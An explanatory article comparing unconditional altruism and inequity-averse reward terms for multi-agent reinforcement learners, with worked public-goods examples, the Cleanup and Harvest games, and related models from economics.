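# Unconditional altruism and fairness-based preferences as defenses against free-riders

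## Free-riders and agents built to care about others' rewards

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is a program that chooses actions and receives a number, its reward, after each one. Training makes the agent more likely to choose actions that bring more reward. Agents that learn only from their own reward often fail to cooperate, even when cooperation would leave all of them better off. Researchers have tried to fix this by borrowing the idea of social preferences from economics and social psychology. A social preference here is a term added to an agent's training signal that depends on the other agents' rewards.

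An unconditionally altruistic agent adds a fixed share of others' rewards to its own, whatever they do. An inequity-averse agent subtracts a penalty from its own reward whenever it earns less or more than others. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, treat the two as distinct motives and build agents that have both. In a group where everyone contributes and earns about the same, an altruistic agent and an inequity-averse one may be hard to tell apart.

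What a selfish agent gains from meeting an agent designed to care about others' rewards depends on what the caring agent does once the selfish one starts taking without giving. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, ask how an agent can sustain cooperation, resist exploitation and induce cooperation in a partner that would otherwise defect. An agent can be very good at the first of these and very bad at the second. They leave the agents' rewards unchanged and have each agent model its opponent instead, but their question applies equally to agents with social preferences.

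### Social dilemmas and free-riders

In a social dilemma, all members of a group do better if everyone cooperates than if nobody does, but each does better by defecting, or at least fears being the only one to cooperate. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) defines this in terms of payoffs. Each player must get more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and more than they would get by cooperating while everyone else defects. Players must also be tempted to defect, through either "greed" or "fear". Under greed, a player gets more by exploiting cooperators than by joining them. Under fear, a player gets more by defecting along with everyone else than by being the only one to cooperate.

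A free-rider is an agent that benefits from others' cooperation without contributing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes when the incentive to free-ride arises: a member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, the member probably loses more by contributing than it gains, and one member's choice has little effect on anyone else's. According to the entry, a group in which nobody contributes has a free-rider problem but no free-riders. A selfish learner, meaning an agent trained only on its own reward, therefore becomes a free-rider only when it benefits from others' contributions.

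There are two kinds of social dilemma. In a public goods dilemma, such as taking turns at cleaning, members have to give something up to provide a good that everyone shares. In a commons dilemma, such as overfishing, the resource already exists, and members have to avoid using it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes overfishing as a free-rider problem too. The good is lasting access to the resource, users contribute by holding back, and each has an incentive not to.

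### The public goods game

The linear public goods game is the simplest dilemma in which to work out who gains what. In the version that the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), analyze, each of n players starts with an endowment y and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. Every unit in the pot pays m to every player, contributor or not:

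payoff = y − own contribution + m × total contributions

The marginal return m lies between 1/n and 1. A player who contributes a unit gets back less than a unit, since m is below 1, so a purely selfish player contributes nothing, whatever the others do. But the group as a whole gets back more than a unit, since m is above 1/n, so the total payoff is highest when everyone contributes everything.

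Take n = 5, m = 0.5 and y = 10. A contributed unit costs its giver 1 and pays 0.5 to each of the five players. The giver ends up 0.5 worse off, the other four gain 2 between them, and the group is ahead by 1.5. If each player gives either all 10 or nothing, the payoffs are:

| Number of contributors | Each contributor gets | Each non-contributor gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | – | 125 |
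| 4 | 20 | 30 | 110 |
| 3 | 15 | 25 | 95 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 65 |
| 0 | – | 10 | 50 |

Both temptations are present and equally large. A player gets 5 more by refusing than by contributing in either case, with 30 instead of 25 when the other four contribute and 10 instead of 5 when they all refuse.

The table also shows how much a selfish agent gains from being grouped with caring ones. A selfish player earns 10 among other selfish players and 30 among four contributors, so each contributor adds 5 to its payoff. It would have earned 25 by contributing alongside them, so 15 of the extra 20 comes from being grouped with contributors and only 5 from refusing to contribute. The free-rider earns 10 more than each contributor because it is 5 better off than under full cooperation and each contributor is 5 worse off. An agent that responds to this gap is therefore responding to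 a number twice as large as the free-rider's gain from refusing.

People do not play this game exactly as the selfish prediction implies, though many come close. Fehr and Schmidt list three experiments by Andreoni with the same group size and marginal return, in which 54 to 66 percent of subjects contributed nothing in the final round.

### How an agent learns, and where a preference enters

Reinforcement learners look for the best move in a table like this one by trial and error, and they may not find it. Each agent has a neural network that takes in what the agent can observe and outputs a probability for each available action. At first these probabilities reflect no knowledge of the game. As the agent acts and collects rewards, another part of its network, the critic, learns to predict how much reward is still to come. If an action turns out better than the critic predicted, the training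 algorithm makes it more likely in similar situations, and if it turns out worse, less likely. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), agents in the two gridworld games trained for at least five million steps.

An independent learner trains its own network on its own experience, with no team reward and no access to the inner workings of the other agents. It treats those agents as part of its environment, and they make learning harder because they are learning too, so their behavior keeps changing. A selfish learner paired with an altruist starts with no representation of "altruist" and learns which actions earn it reward with that partner.

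A social preference changes one thing in this procedure. Before the training algorithm sees the reward, the designer adds the preference term:

subjective reward = reward from the environment + preference term

Hughes and colleagues call this sum the "subjective reward." The rest of the algorithm is unchanged, and the agent gets no instruction to be kind or fair. An altruist's subjective reward rises when a neighbor earns something, which makes the altruist more likely to repeat whatever it did shortly before. An inequity-averse agent's subjective reward falls when a gap in rewards opens, so the agent drifts toward actions that keep gaps small. It finds these actions by trial and error, and they may not be ones the designer likes.

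Such a term usually needs the other agents' rewards as an input. Hughes and colleagues let every agent see a running record of each player's recent rewards. Mohamed and colleagues object that such a record is available in simulation but rarely outside it, and have each agent use its own model to estimate the others' rewards.

Researchers measure a group's performance by its collective return, the sum of the rewards the environment gives to all agents. This sum excludes the preference terms because an altruist's subjective reward rises when a neighbor eats an apple, so including them would count the same apple more than once. The collective return can be high even when rewards are divided very unequally, so Mohamed and colleagues also report the return of the worst-off agent.

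### Cleanup and Harvest

Most of the experiments with learning agents use two small video games, one from each family of dilemma. Hughes and colleagues put five agents on a two-dimensional grid, where each agent sees only a 15-by-15 window of squares around itself. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats.

In Cleanup, the public good is a clean river. The river feeds an orchard where apples grow, but it fills with waste. As the waste builds up, the apples grow more slowly, and past a certain level they stop growing. Every episode begins just beyond that level, so no one eats until somebody cleans. Cleaning earns no reward, and the river is away from the orchard, so an agent that goes to clean leaves the apples to those still in the orchard, including free-riders, which never leave it.

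Refusing to contribute is the better choice in the linear game whatever the others do, but not necessarily in Cleanup, where an agent whose companions never clean earns nothing unless it cleans the river itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a free-rider problem can exist even where contributing would serve a member's own interest if few others contributed.

Harvest is the commons game. The apples are there from the start, and they grow back faster when more apples are left nearby. On each step, an apple reappears in an empty spot with a probability of 5 percent if at least three apples remain within two squares, 2 percent if two remain and 0.5 percent if one remains. If none remain, the patch grows no more apples for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Agents cooperate by leaving a patch's last apples uneaten, while free-riders eat them and rely on the patches that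 others have spared.

In both games, an agent can fire a beam at another agent. A hit lowers the sender's reward by 1, the value of one apple, and the target's by 50, so the collective return drops by 51. A miss has no effect on reward. Mohamed and colleagues keep the same beam in their seven-agent version of Harvest. An earlier version of the game used a timeout beam instead of the fine, so results from different Harvest papers are not always comparable.

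Cleanup and Harvest are complex enough that it is not obvious whether they satisfy the definition of a social dilemma, so Hughes and colleagues tested them. In Cleanup, they took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small group reward so that they would cooperate. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from gathering apples where few were left. They then trained the agents, compared what cooperators and defectors earned as the number of cooperators changed, and found that both games satisfy the definition.

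### What an agent can do about a free-rider

A contributor that meets a free-rider can subsidize it by continuing to contribute, since the free-rider profits from every unit, withdraw by ceasing to contribute in response, or punish it by giving up some of its own reward to lower the free-rider's. The plain public goods game has no way to punish, so Fehr and Schmidt add a second stage in which players see who gave what and can pay to take money from one another, at a cost below 1 per unit taken. With the beam in Cleanup and Harvest, the punisher gives up only 0.02 units of reward for each unit the target loses.

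In the earlier game with four contributors and one free-rider, one contributor now chooses its response while the other three keep giving. We assume it can punish the free-rider by spending 1 to take away 10. In the bottom row, all four contributors withdraw together.

| Response | The responding agent gets | The free-rider gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | 20 | 30 | 110 |
| Withdrawal by one | 25 | 25 | 95 |
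| Punishment by one | 19 | 20 | 99 |
| Withdrawal by all four | 10 | 10 | 50 |

The best defense depends on what the designer wants to protect. For the agent's own return, withdrawing alone looks best, at 25, but if all four contributors withdraw, each ends up with 10, half of what they get under the subsidy. For the agent's standing relative to the free-rider, withdrawal closes the gap completely whether one contributor withdraws or all four do, and the group total is irrelevant. For the group's return, the subsidy is best in every round in which the free-rider doesn't change its behavior.

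Murase and Baek (2021), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, define two of these aims for repeated play. A strategy has "defensibility" if no co-player can earn more than its user in the long run, and "efficiency" if a group in which everyone uses it reaches full cooperation. Defecting forever trivially satisfies defensibility, but if everyone does it in the five-player game, the group earns only 50 out of a possible 125. Murase and Baek construct a strategy with both properties, but it has to remember the last 2n − 1 rounds, which is nine rounds for five players. Their strategy is also a hand-built rule, whereas an agent with a social preference has to learn its response.

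When one contributor in a group withdraws, the free-rider loses 5, but so does each of the three players who did nothing wrong. Partly for this reason, Morri and colleagues restrict their method to two players, where it is clear who defected and who bears the response. Fehr and Schmidt show that in larger groups, under some conditions, one selfish player is enough to stop everyone else from contributing, even if the others care strongly about equity.

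These figures all assume that the free-rider's behavior stays fixed, but a selfish learner can change. Under a subsidy, it keeps finding that it gets a reward of 30 by refusing and 25 by contributing. Withdrawal lowers its reward but leaves that difference of 5 within any single round, so it has a reason to change only if its own contributions would bring the others back. Punishment changes the difference, and any expected loss above 5 for refusing makes contributing the better choice. If the free-rider then contributes, the group total becomes 125 and the others no longer give up reward to punish it.

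It can also be hard to tell which response is occurring. In experiments with people, contributions typically start fairly high and fall over the rounds. The obvious explanation is that cooperators give less after their partners disappoint them. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* offers a rival explanation, that people gradually learn what earns them the most. Falling contributions among trained agents could have either cause, so an experimenter who wants to attribute them to a preference needs a comparison group of agents without that preference.

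## How the two kinds of preference are written down

Altruism and inequity aversion differ in the preference term that the designer adds to the reward. Economists developed both terms for games played once, where each player gets a single payoff, and the formulas are easiest to compare there. A player's utility in such a game is its payoff plus its preference term, and it corresponds to an agent's subjective reward.

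### Altruism

An unconditional altruist gains something from every unit that anyone else receives:

utility = own payoff + w × (sum of the others' payoffs)

The weight w is a positive constant. In *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, Hashidate (2026) uses the two-player version and calls the weight "pure altruism." A player with w = 0 is selfish, while one with w = 1 values a unit that goes to anyone else as much as a unit it receives itself, so it tries to maximize the group total. A negative w would make the player spiteful.

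Some designers use the average of the others' payoffs instead of the sum:

utility = own payoff + a × (average of the others' payoffs)

Mohamed and colleagues' purely benevolent agents have a term of this type. The average is the sum divided by n − 1, so a weight a on the average is equivalent to a weight w = a/(n − 1) on the sum. With five players, a weight of 1 on the average is the same preference as a weight of 0.25 on the sum.

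The weights a and w are easy to confuse, but a applies to the average of the other players' payoffs and w to their sum. In the public goods game with five players, if four contribute and one does not, each contributor gets 20 and the free-rider gets 30. For any one contributor, the other players' payoffs total 90 and average 22.5. An altruist with a = 1 values this outcome at 20 + 22.5 = 42.5, while an altruist with w = 1 values it at 20 + 90 = 110, the group total. A designer who works with averages would have to set a = 4 to match the second agent.

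The two versions also behave differently as the group grows. If w stays fixed, the others' payoffs carry more total weight with every player who joins. If a stays fixed, their total weight is constant and each individual counts for less. An agent with a = 1 gives its partner full weight in a two-player game and gives each of its four companions a quarter of that in a five-player game. A weight that a researcher tuned on pairs therefore means something else in a larger group. (Labels vary too. Wei and colleagues set their agents' altruism through a "selfishness coefficient.")

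### Inequity aversion

Fehr and Schmidt proposed the standard formula for inequity aversion in 1999:

utility = own payoff − α × (average shortfall) − β × (average lead)

A player's shortfall against another player is how much more the other player has, or zero if the other player does not have more. A player's lead is how much less the other player has, or zero if the other player does not have less. Each average is the sum of the player's shortfalls or leads divided by n − 1, so the zeros are included. Fehr and Schmidt divide by n − 1 so that the strength of the preference does not depend on group size.

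In the outcome with one free-rider, a contributor is 10 behind one player and level with the other three, so its average shortfall is 10/4 = 2.5 and its average lead is zero. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.4, its utility is 20 − 0.8 × 2.5 = 18. The free-rider is 10 ahead of all four others, so its average lead is 10. If it had the same preference, its utility would be 30 − 0.4 × 10 = 26. The free-rider would lose 4 to the penalty while a contributor loses 2, even though α is twice as large as β, because the gap of 10 enters the free-rider's average four times and each contributor's only once.

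In a two-player game, a player who is ahead and whose weight β is 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At β = 1, the player would throw a dollar away just to reduce its lead. Fehr and Schmidt find this implausible, so they require β to be below 1. They set no upper limit on α. A player who is behind will give up a dollar if doing so costs the other player at least (1 + α)/α dollars, which is 1.25 dollars at α = 4. This willingness to pay leads players to punish others. Fehr and Schmidt also assume that β is not negative, although they believe that some people enjoy being ahead, and that α is at least as large as β, because people tend to mind being behind more than being ahead.

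These limits describe people, so a designer of artificial agents can ignore them. More important here, the formula is "self-centered," in Fehr and Schmidt's term, meaning that a player compares itself with each of the others but does not care about gaps among them. A contributor with this preference minds that the free-rider has 10 more than it does, but does not mind that the free-rider also has 10 more than another contributor.

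### One more unit for someone else

The two families differ in how an agent's utility changes when another player gets one extra unit and everyone else's payoff stays the same.

When someone else receives one more unit, the altruist's utility rises by w, regardless of who received it or how much they already had. The inequity-averse agent's utility rises by β/(n − 1) if the recipient was behind the agent and falls by α/(n − 1) if the recipient was ahead. Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, call a preference altruistic if utility always rises with the other's payoff, and describe inequity aversion as a conditional form of altruism, envy or both. An inequity-averse agent is altruistic toward those poorer than itself and spiteful toward those richer.

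The formula has a kink at equality. If all five players have 25 and one of them receives a windfall, an inequity-averse player among the others loses α/(n − 1) in utility per unit of the windfall. If one of them suffers a loss instead, that player loses β/(n − 1) per unit. So even in a group that cooperates perfectly, where the two designs may act alike, another player's windfall lowers the inequity-averse player's utility but raises the altruist's.

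Neither formula has a term for who contributed. The altruist ignores free-riding, and the inequity-averse agent reacts to it only through its effect on payoffs.

In one experimental version of this test, which Fehr and Schmidt describe in their survey, the person choosing gets 4 whatever happens and picks one of three divisions for the other two players: 14 and 5, 11 and 6, or 8 and 7. A selfish chooser is indifferent. An altruist picks the first because the total is highest. An inequity-averse chooser is behind both players in every division and picks the last, where the two shortfalls add up to 7 instead of 9 or 11. Among 291 subjects who were not students of economics or business, 51 percent chose the most equal division and 28 percent the one with the highest total. Among 167 who were, 26 percent chose the most equal division and 56 percent the one with the highest total. Both preferences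 evidently exist, and which is more common depends a good deal on who is choosing. But the choice did not affect the chooser's own payoff, so these figures don't show how much either group would have given up to get the division they preferred.

### Aversion to being ahead on its own

A designer can set α to zero and keep β. The resulting agent gains β/(n − 1) when a poorer player receives a unit and is indifferent when a richer player does. It is never spiteful, but it fails the strict definition of altruism because its utility does not always rise when another player gains. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least β, which rules out this agent as a description of people. Hughes and colleagues built such agents, and the results make up half of the evidence on inequity aversion in learning agents.

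This agent has no goodwill toward a free-rider that is ahead, so it is not a mild altruist. It also has no motive to close the gap by making the free-rider worse off, so it lacks most of what people associate with fairness, particularly resentment of a cheat.

### Two formulas called social value orientation

Social value orientation is a term from social psychology for how a person likes to divide resources between themselves and others. Researchers write it as an angle, where 0° means the person cares only about their own outcome and 90° means they care only about other people's. Two quite different formulas for artificial agents are both called social value orientation, and they fall into different families under the test.

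Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use the angle θ to set fixed weights:

utility = cos θ × own payoff + sin θ × (average of the others' payoffs)

This is unconditional altruism in different units. Dividing by cos θ gives an average weight of a = tan θ, so an angle of 45° means a = 1, or w = 0.25 with five players. An agent values each of its four companions as much as itself when tan θ = 4, an angle of about 76°. Mohamed and colleagues also use fixed weights, but they add the weighted sum to the agent's own reward, so the agent's own reward counts twice. In a one-shot game, their formula with an angle of 45° and a strength of 1 gives a ≈ 0.41.

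McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, treat the angle as a target. They compute the actual angle from what everyone has received, as the arctangent of the others' average payoff divided by the agent's own, and penalize the agent for missing the target:

utility = own payoff − k × |target angle − actual angle|

The constant k sets the strength of the penalty. When the agent is level with the others' average, the actual angle is 45°, so an agent with a 45° target loses utility whenever it is ahead of or behind that average. A gain for someone else raises the agent's utility if it is ahead, because the gain moves the angle toward the target, and lowers its utility if it is behind. This pattern is characteristic of a fairness preference, and McKee and colleagues compare their 45° agents to earlier work on inequity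 aversion.

They compare a 0° target to selfishness and a 90° target to strong reward sharing. The comparison to reward sharing is sound because, with positive payoffs, the actual angle never reaches 90°, so any gain for the others brings it closer to the target. The comparison to selfishness is less exact. Unless k is zero, an agent with a 0° target loses utility whenever the others gain, so the formula makes it somewhat spiteful as well as selfish.

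The table applies five preferences to the outcome with one free-rider, from the position of a contributor who gets 20. For the target-angle agent, k = 20 and angles are in radians.

| Preference | Utility | Change if the free-rider gains 1 | Change if a fellow contributor loses 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism, w = 0.25 | 42.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Inequity aversion, α = 0.8, β = 0.4 | 18 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
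| Aversion to being ahead only, β = 0.4 | 20 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Fixed weights at 45° | 30.1 | +0.18 | −0.18 |
| Target angle of 45° | 18.8 | −0.11 | +0.11 |

The fixed weights at 45° reproduce the altruist's row, scaled down by cos 45°. In the last row, the target-angle agent is better off when a fellow contributor loses, because it compares itself only with the average, and any loss brings the average down toward its own 20. In their survey, Fehr and Schmidt point out the same flaw in another economic model that relies on averages, where a player below the average wants to reduce anyone's income, even that of someone much poorer. Such an agent can notice that it is behind, but its preference gives it no reason to target the free-rider in particular.

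The name of a preference is not enough to classify it as altruistic or fairness-based. *Fairness over Equality* (2026), for example, trains one set of agents with inequity aversion and another with social value orientation as separate baselines. The formula used for social value orientation determines whether such a pair compares fairness with altruism or two forms of fairness.

### A formula that contains both families

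Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, wrote a two-player model in which altruism and inequity aversion are special cases:

utility = (1 − c) × own payoff + c × (other's payoff)

The weight c takes the value ρ when the player is ahead and σ when it is behind. Setting ρ = β and σ = −α gives Fehr and Schmidt's formula. Setting ρ = σ gives unconditional altruism with w = c/(1 − c), so c = 0.2 corresponds to w = 0.25. Charness and Rabin's social-welfare preferences fall between these two cases, with both weights positive but ρ larger. A player with these preferences always values gains to others, and values them more when the others are poorer than itself. An agent averse only to being ahead has σ = 0, which is the border between Fehr and Schmidt's preferences and social-welfare preferences.

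Charness and Rabin tested the model on 467 people who made 1,697 decisions in 29 games. Players who were ahead put a large weight on the other player's payoff. Players who were behind put a weight close to zero on it, provided that the other player had not mistreated them. This is evidence against inequity aversion, which requires the weight when behind, σ, to be negative. In one game, which Fehr and Schmidt's survey also reports, a player chose between 400 for each player and 375 for themselves with 750 for the other. An inequity-averse player would reject the second option even if it left their own payoff at 400. An altruist would accept it if w exceeded 25/350, or about 0.07, and 49 percent of subjects chose it. But in a questionnaire with a larger gap, 62 percent preferred 400 each to 400 for themselves and 2,000 for the other person.

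Unlike the basic formulas, the model also lowers the weight c by a fixed amount if the other player has misbehaved. A player with c = 0.2 and a reduction of 0.3 ends up at −0.1, so it goes from helping to being willing to hurt. Charness and Rabin found this drop in their data. So for two players with the same payoffs, the weight can differ depending on what one of them did.

### Reciprocity

Reciprocity models go further by making an agent's kindness depend on why the other player acted. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, shows that no formula based on payoffs alone can do this. In his example, a man and a woman want to spend the evening together, but he prefers the opera and she prefers boxing. Suppose he expects her to go to boxing. If he thinks she expects him there too, he sees her choice as good for both of them and joins her. If he thinks she expects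 him at the opera, he concludes that she is ruining her own evening to ruin his, and he may go to the opera to hurt her back. Her action and the payoffs he can choose between are the same in both cases, but his best reply changes because he holds different beliefs about what she expects.

Rabin's players still care about payoffs, and in Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, payoffs matter even when there is no intention to judge. Their measure of kindness is a product:

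kindness = (own payoff − other's payoff) × intention factor

The intention factor is 1 if the other player had a real alternative. Otherwise it is a number ε between 0 and 1 that varies from person to person. A player with ε = 1 judges only the outcome, as in Fehr and Schmidt's model, and a player with ε = 0 judges only intentions. The player gains utility from raising a kind player's payoff and from lowering an unkind player's payoff.

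Falk and Fischbacher have evidence that ε lies between those extremes. They asked 111 people to rate, from −100 to +100, how kind it was of someone to keep 8 francs out of 10 and pass on 2. The average rating was about −72 when that person could have chosen any division and about −32 when they had no choice. Behavior followed a similar pattern in an experiment they cite, where 44 percent of people rejected a split of 8 to 2 when the proposer could have offered 5 to 5, and 27 percent rejected it when the only alternative was 2 to 8. Inequity aversion predicts the same rejection rate in both cases, because the payoffs from accepting are the same in both, and so are the payoffs from rejecting.

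An agent built this way could in principle be lenient with a companion that cannot contribute and strict with one that refuses to. Neither w nor the pair α and β can express that distinction. However, the agent needs a model of what others could have done and, in Rabin's case, of what they believe, while the two simpler preferences need only a list of rewards.

### From one payoff to a stream of rewards

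In Cleanup and Harvest there is no single payoff to compare. Rewards arrive one apple at a time, and different agents eat on different steps. Hughes and colleagues therefore replaced each payoff in the comparison with a running sum of that agent's recent rewards:

running sum now = γλ × (running sum one step ago) + reward now

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values future rewards, and λ is a parameter the designer chooses. Their product is below 1, so older rewards count for less in the running sum. On each step, the agent's subjective reward is the reward it has just received, minus α times the average amount by which its running sum trails those of the other agents, minus β times the average amount by which its running sum leads theirs.

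This step is necessary because a formula that compared only current rewards could penalize an agent more for catching up than for staying behind. Suppose two agents each eat one apple, the first on step 1 and the second on step 2. The second agent's penalty would be α on step 1 for being behind and β on step 2 for being ahead, a total of α + β. If it had never eaten, its penalty would have been only α.

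Now suppose the running sums fade by 10 percent per step, so that γλ = 0.9. If the second agent never eats, its shortfall is 1, then 0.9, then 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10, so its total penalty is 10α. If it eats on step 2, it is behind by 1 for one step and then ahead by 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. That lead adds up to 1, so the total penalty is α + β. Catching up now brings a much smaller penalty than staying behind whenever β is not much larger than α.

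Because the same gap lowers the agent's reward on many steps, the weights no longer have their one-shot meaning. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. That β is a tenth of the 0.5 at which a person would give a dollar away, but if the sums fade by 10 percent per step, a one-apple lead over everyone lowers the agent's total reward by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, before discounting.

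Unconditional altruism does not need running sums, because an apple multiplied by w adds the same amount to the total no matter which step it arrives on. Madhushani and colleagues leave them out. Mohamed and colleagues use running sums in all their preference terms, including the benevolent one. At γλ = 0.9, each apple is therefore counted about ten times, and an average weight of 0.1 acts roughly like a weight of 1.

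Running sums also put the penalty close in time to the behavior that caused it. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the preference term, aversion to being ahead stopped helping in Cleanup. In Harvest, aversion to being behind produced effective policing only when the penalty coincided with the overeating.

A running sum counts only past rewards, though. Mohamed and colleagues note that an agent that has just cleaned the river therefore looks worse off than the others, even though apples will soon grow for it. They add an estimate of what each agent is about to earn, which the observing agent gets by using its own critic to value that agent's position. Of the versions of inequity aversion they tried without access to others' rewards, the one that put the penalty in the reward and included this estimate worked best.

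## Unconditional altruism keeps paying the free-rider

In the public goods game, an altruist loses 1 − m on each unit it contributes, while each of the other n − 1 players gains m, which the altruist weights by w. It contributes if the gains it values are at least as large as its own loss:

w × (n − 1) × m ≥ 1 − m, or w ≥ (1 − m)/((n − 1)m)

With five players and m = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5/(4 × 0.5) = 0.25. An altruist with w = 0.25 would be indifferent, so this example uses w = 0.3.

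| Other players who contribute | Altruist's utility if it contributes | Altruist's utility if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 + 0.3 × 100 = 55 | 30 + 0.3 × 80 = 54 |
| 3 | 20 + 0.3 × 90 = 47 | 25 + 0.3 × 70 = 46 |
| 0 | 5 + 0.3 × 60 = 23 | 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 22 |

Contributing is better by 1 in every row. The pot pays each player 0.5 per unit however full it is, so the other players' contributions change everyone's payoff but not the effect of the altruist's own unit. The threshold therefore doesn't depend on what the others contribute, and a free-rider doesn't change the altruist's choice. This altruist contributes even when none of the other four players does, and ends up with 5 while each of them gets 15.

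The altruist keeps giving partly because the free-rider gains from it. If the altruist ignored that gain, it would value each unit it gives at 0.3 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.45, counting only the benefit to the other three players. This is less than the 0.5 it loses per unit, so it would stop giving.

In other versions of the game, the altruist responds in a way that favors the free-rider. *Motives for Giving*, by Ashley, Ball and Eckel, describes a model in which pure altruists care about the total amount of the public good. They give more when others give less, so they make up part of what a free-rider holds back. Ashley and colleagues looked for this pattern in the round-by-round data of two classic experiments, with 84 and 80 subjects, and found less support for pure altruism than for any other motive they considered. Subjects moved toward the group's average contribution, and did so more strongly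 when they had been giving more than the average. The model therefore describes most people poorly, though a designer can still build an agent that behaves this way.

### Why an altruist does not punish

Suppose a punisher gives up c to take one unit from another player. Each unit of punishment then lowers a selfish player's utility by c and an altruist's by c + w, because the altruist also cares about the other player's loss. Neither would punish in a single round, but the altruist has the stronger reason not to. If giving up 1 takes 10 from the free-rider, the altruist with w = 0.3 loses 1 + 3 = 4 in utility. Firing the beam in Cleanup or Harvest, which takes 1 from the player who fires it and 50 from the player it hits, would lower the altruist's utility by 16.

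People show a weaker version of this. Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, cite an experiment in which American students who were one standard deviation more altruistic spent 0.13 standard deviations less on punishing low contributors. In another study they cite, Russian adults punished low contributors less if they had contributed more themselves, after the researchers controlled for how much less the target had contributed than the punisher.

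Hwang and Bowles also model players who are both altruistic and vengeful. Each player values another's payoff at a + r × (conduct score), where a is the altruism weight on the others' average payoff, r is the strength of reciprocity, and the conduct score runs from −1 for someone who contributes nothing to +1 for someone who contributes everything. A player punishes anyone for whom this sum is negative. With r = 0.1 and no altruism, anyone who contributes less than half of the maximum gets punished. With a = 0.04, the threshold drops to 30 percent, and with a = 0.1, even a complete free-rider goes unpunished.

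Players in the model foresee this. If the marginal return is 0.3 and the cost of contributing rises with the square of the contribution, as Hwang and Bowles assume, then over this range everyone contributes just enough to escape punishment. A little altruism can therefore be worse than none in a group that relies on punishment, since raising it from 0 to 0.04 cuts contributions from 50 to 30 percent of the maximum. Past that point altruism raises contributions again, but by their formula contributions don't return to 50 percent until altruism reaches about 0.67.

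### The argument that altruism invites exploitation

The economist James Buchanan described the best-known version of the problem in 1975 and called it the Samaritan's dilemma. A Samaritan decides whether to help, and a recipient decides whether to work. The Samaritan prefers to help whatever the recipient does, but would most like to help someone who works. The recipient would work if the Samaritan didn't help, but prefers being helped without working. Since the Samaritan helps either way, the recipient doesn't work.

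If an altruist acts the same way whatever the other player does, and the other player learns this and gains by defecting, then the other player defects and the altruist keeps cooperating. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, apply similar reasoning to families, arguing that altruism often makes people exploitable and can lead family members to act in ways that make them all worse off. They add that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they are reluctant to punish betrayals.

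Altruism causes more free-riding in some games than in others. In the linear public goods game, a selfish player refuses to contribute whatever the others do, so an altruist raises the free-rider's payoff but doesn't create the incentive to free-ride. Cleanup is closer to Buchanan's account, because a selfish agent has a reason to clean when its companions never do, but loses that reason when one of them always cleans.

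The altruist is also not obviously a victim. According to *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, Buchanan assumed nothing about why the Samaritan helps, and altruism alone does not produce his dilemma. The Samaritan must also dislike helping someone who gives nothing back. *Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma. A Constitutional Perspective* similarly concludes that once altruism passes a certain threshold, the game ends in the outcome Buchanan described, but that this outcome is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make one player better off by that player's own standards without making the other worse off.

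The altruist in the table, for example, values contributing at 47 and refusing at 46 when the group has one free-rider, so contributing is the right choice by its subjective reward. The loss appears only in the reward from the environment, where it gets 20 instead of 25. A designer who wants the agent to earn well would object to this loss, but the agent's training signal doesn't reflect it.

### When a far-sighted altruist withholds or punishes

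The assumption that an altruist's behavior is fixed holds for a single round of the linear game. Over many rounds, an altruist who puts a fixed weight on others' payoffs can still adjust its behavior to what others do if that raises the weighted total of payoffs.

In the earlier example of an altruist with w = 0.3, three other contributors and one free-rider, punishing the free-rider lowers the altruist's utility by 4. If the free-rider then contributes for one round, the altruist and the other three contributors each gain 5 and the free-rider loses 5, which raises the altruist's utility by 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 8. Punishment is therefore worthwhile if it has a better than even chance of making the free-rider contribute for one round. A selfish contributor would lose 1 by punishing and gain 5 if it worked, so a one in five chance would be enough. Withholding contributions lowers the altruist's utility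 by only 1 per round, but it hurts the other contributors and works only if the free-rider learns that contributing makes the altruist contribute again.

Far-sighted altruists can therefore deter free-riders, but their threats are weaker. *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?* (Nakao, 2008) shows when this matters, using a model in which two players repeatedly give each other gifts. A gift of size x is worth x to the receiver. If either player cheats, both permanently revert to what they would give if there were only one round. Selfish players would then give nothing, while altruists would still give something, so cheating is punished less severely. But altruists also gain less from cheating.

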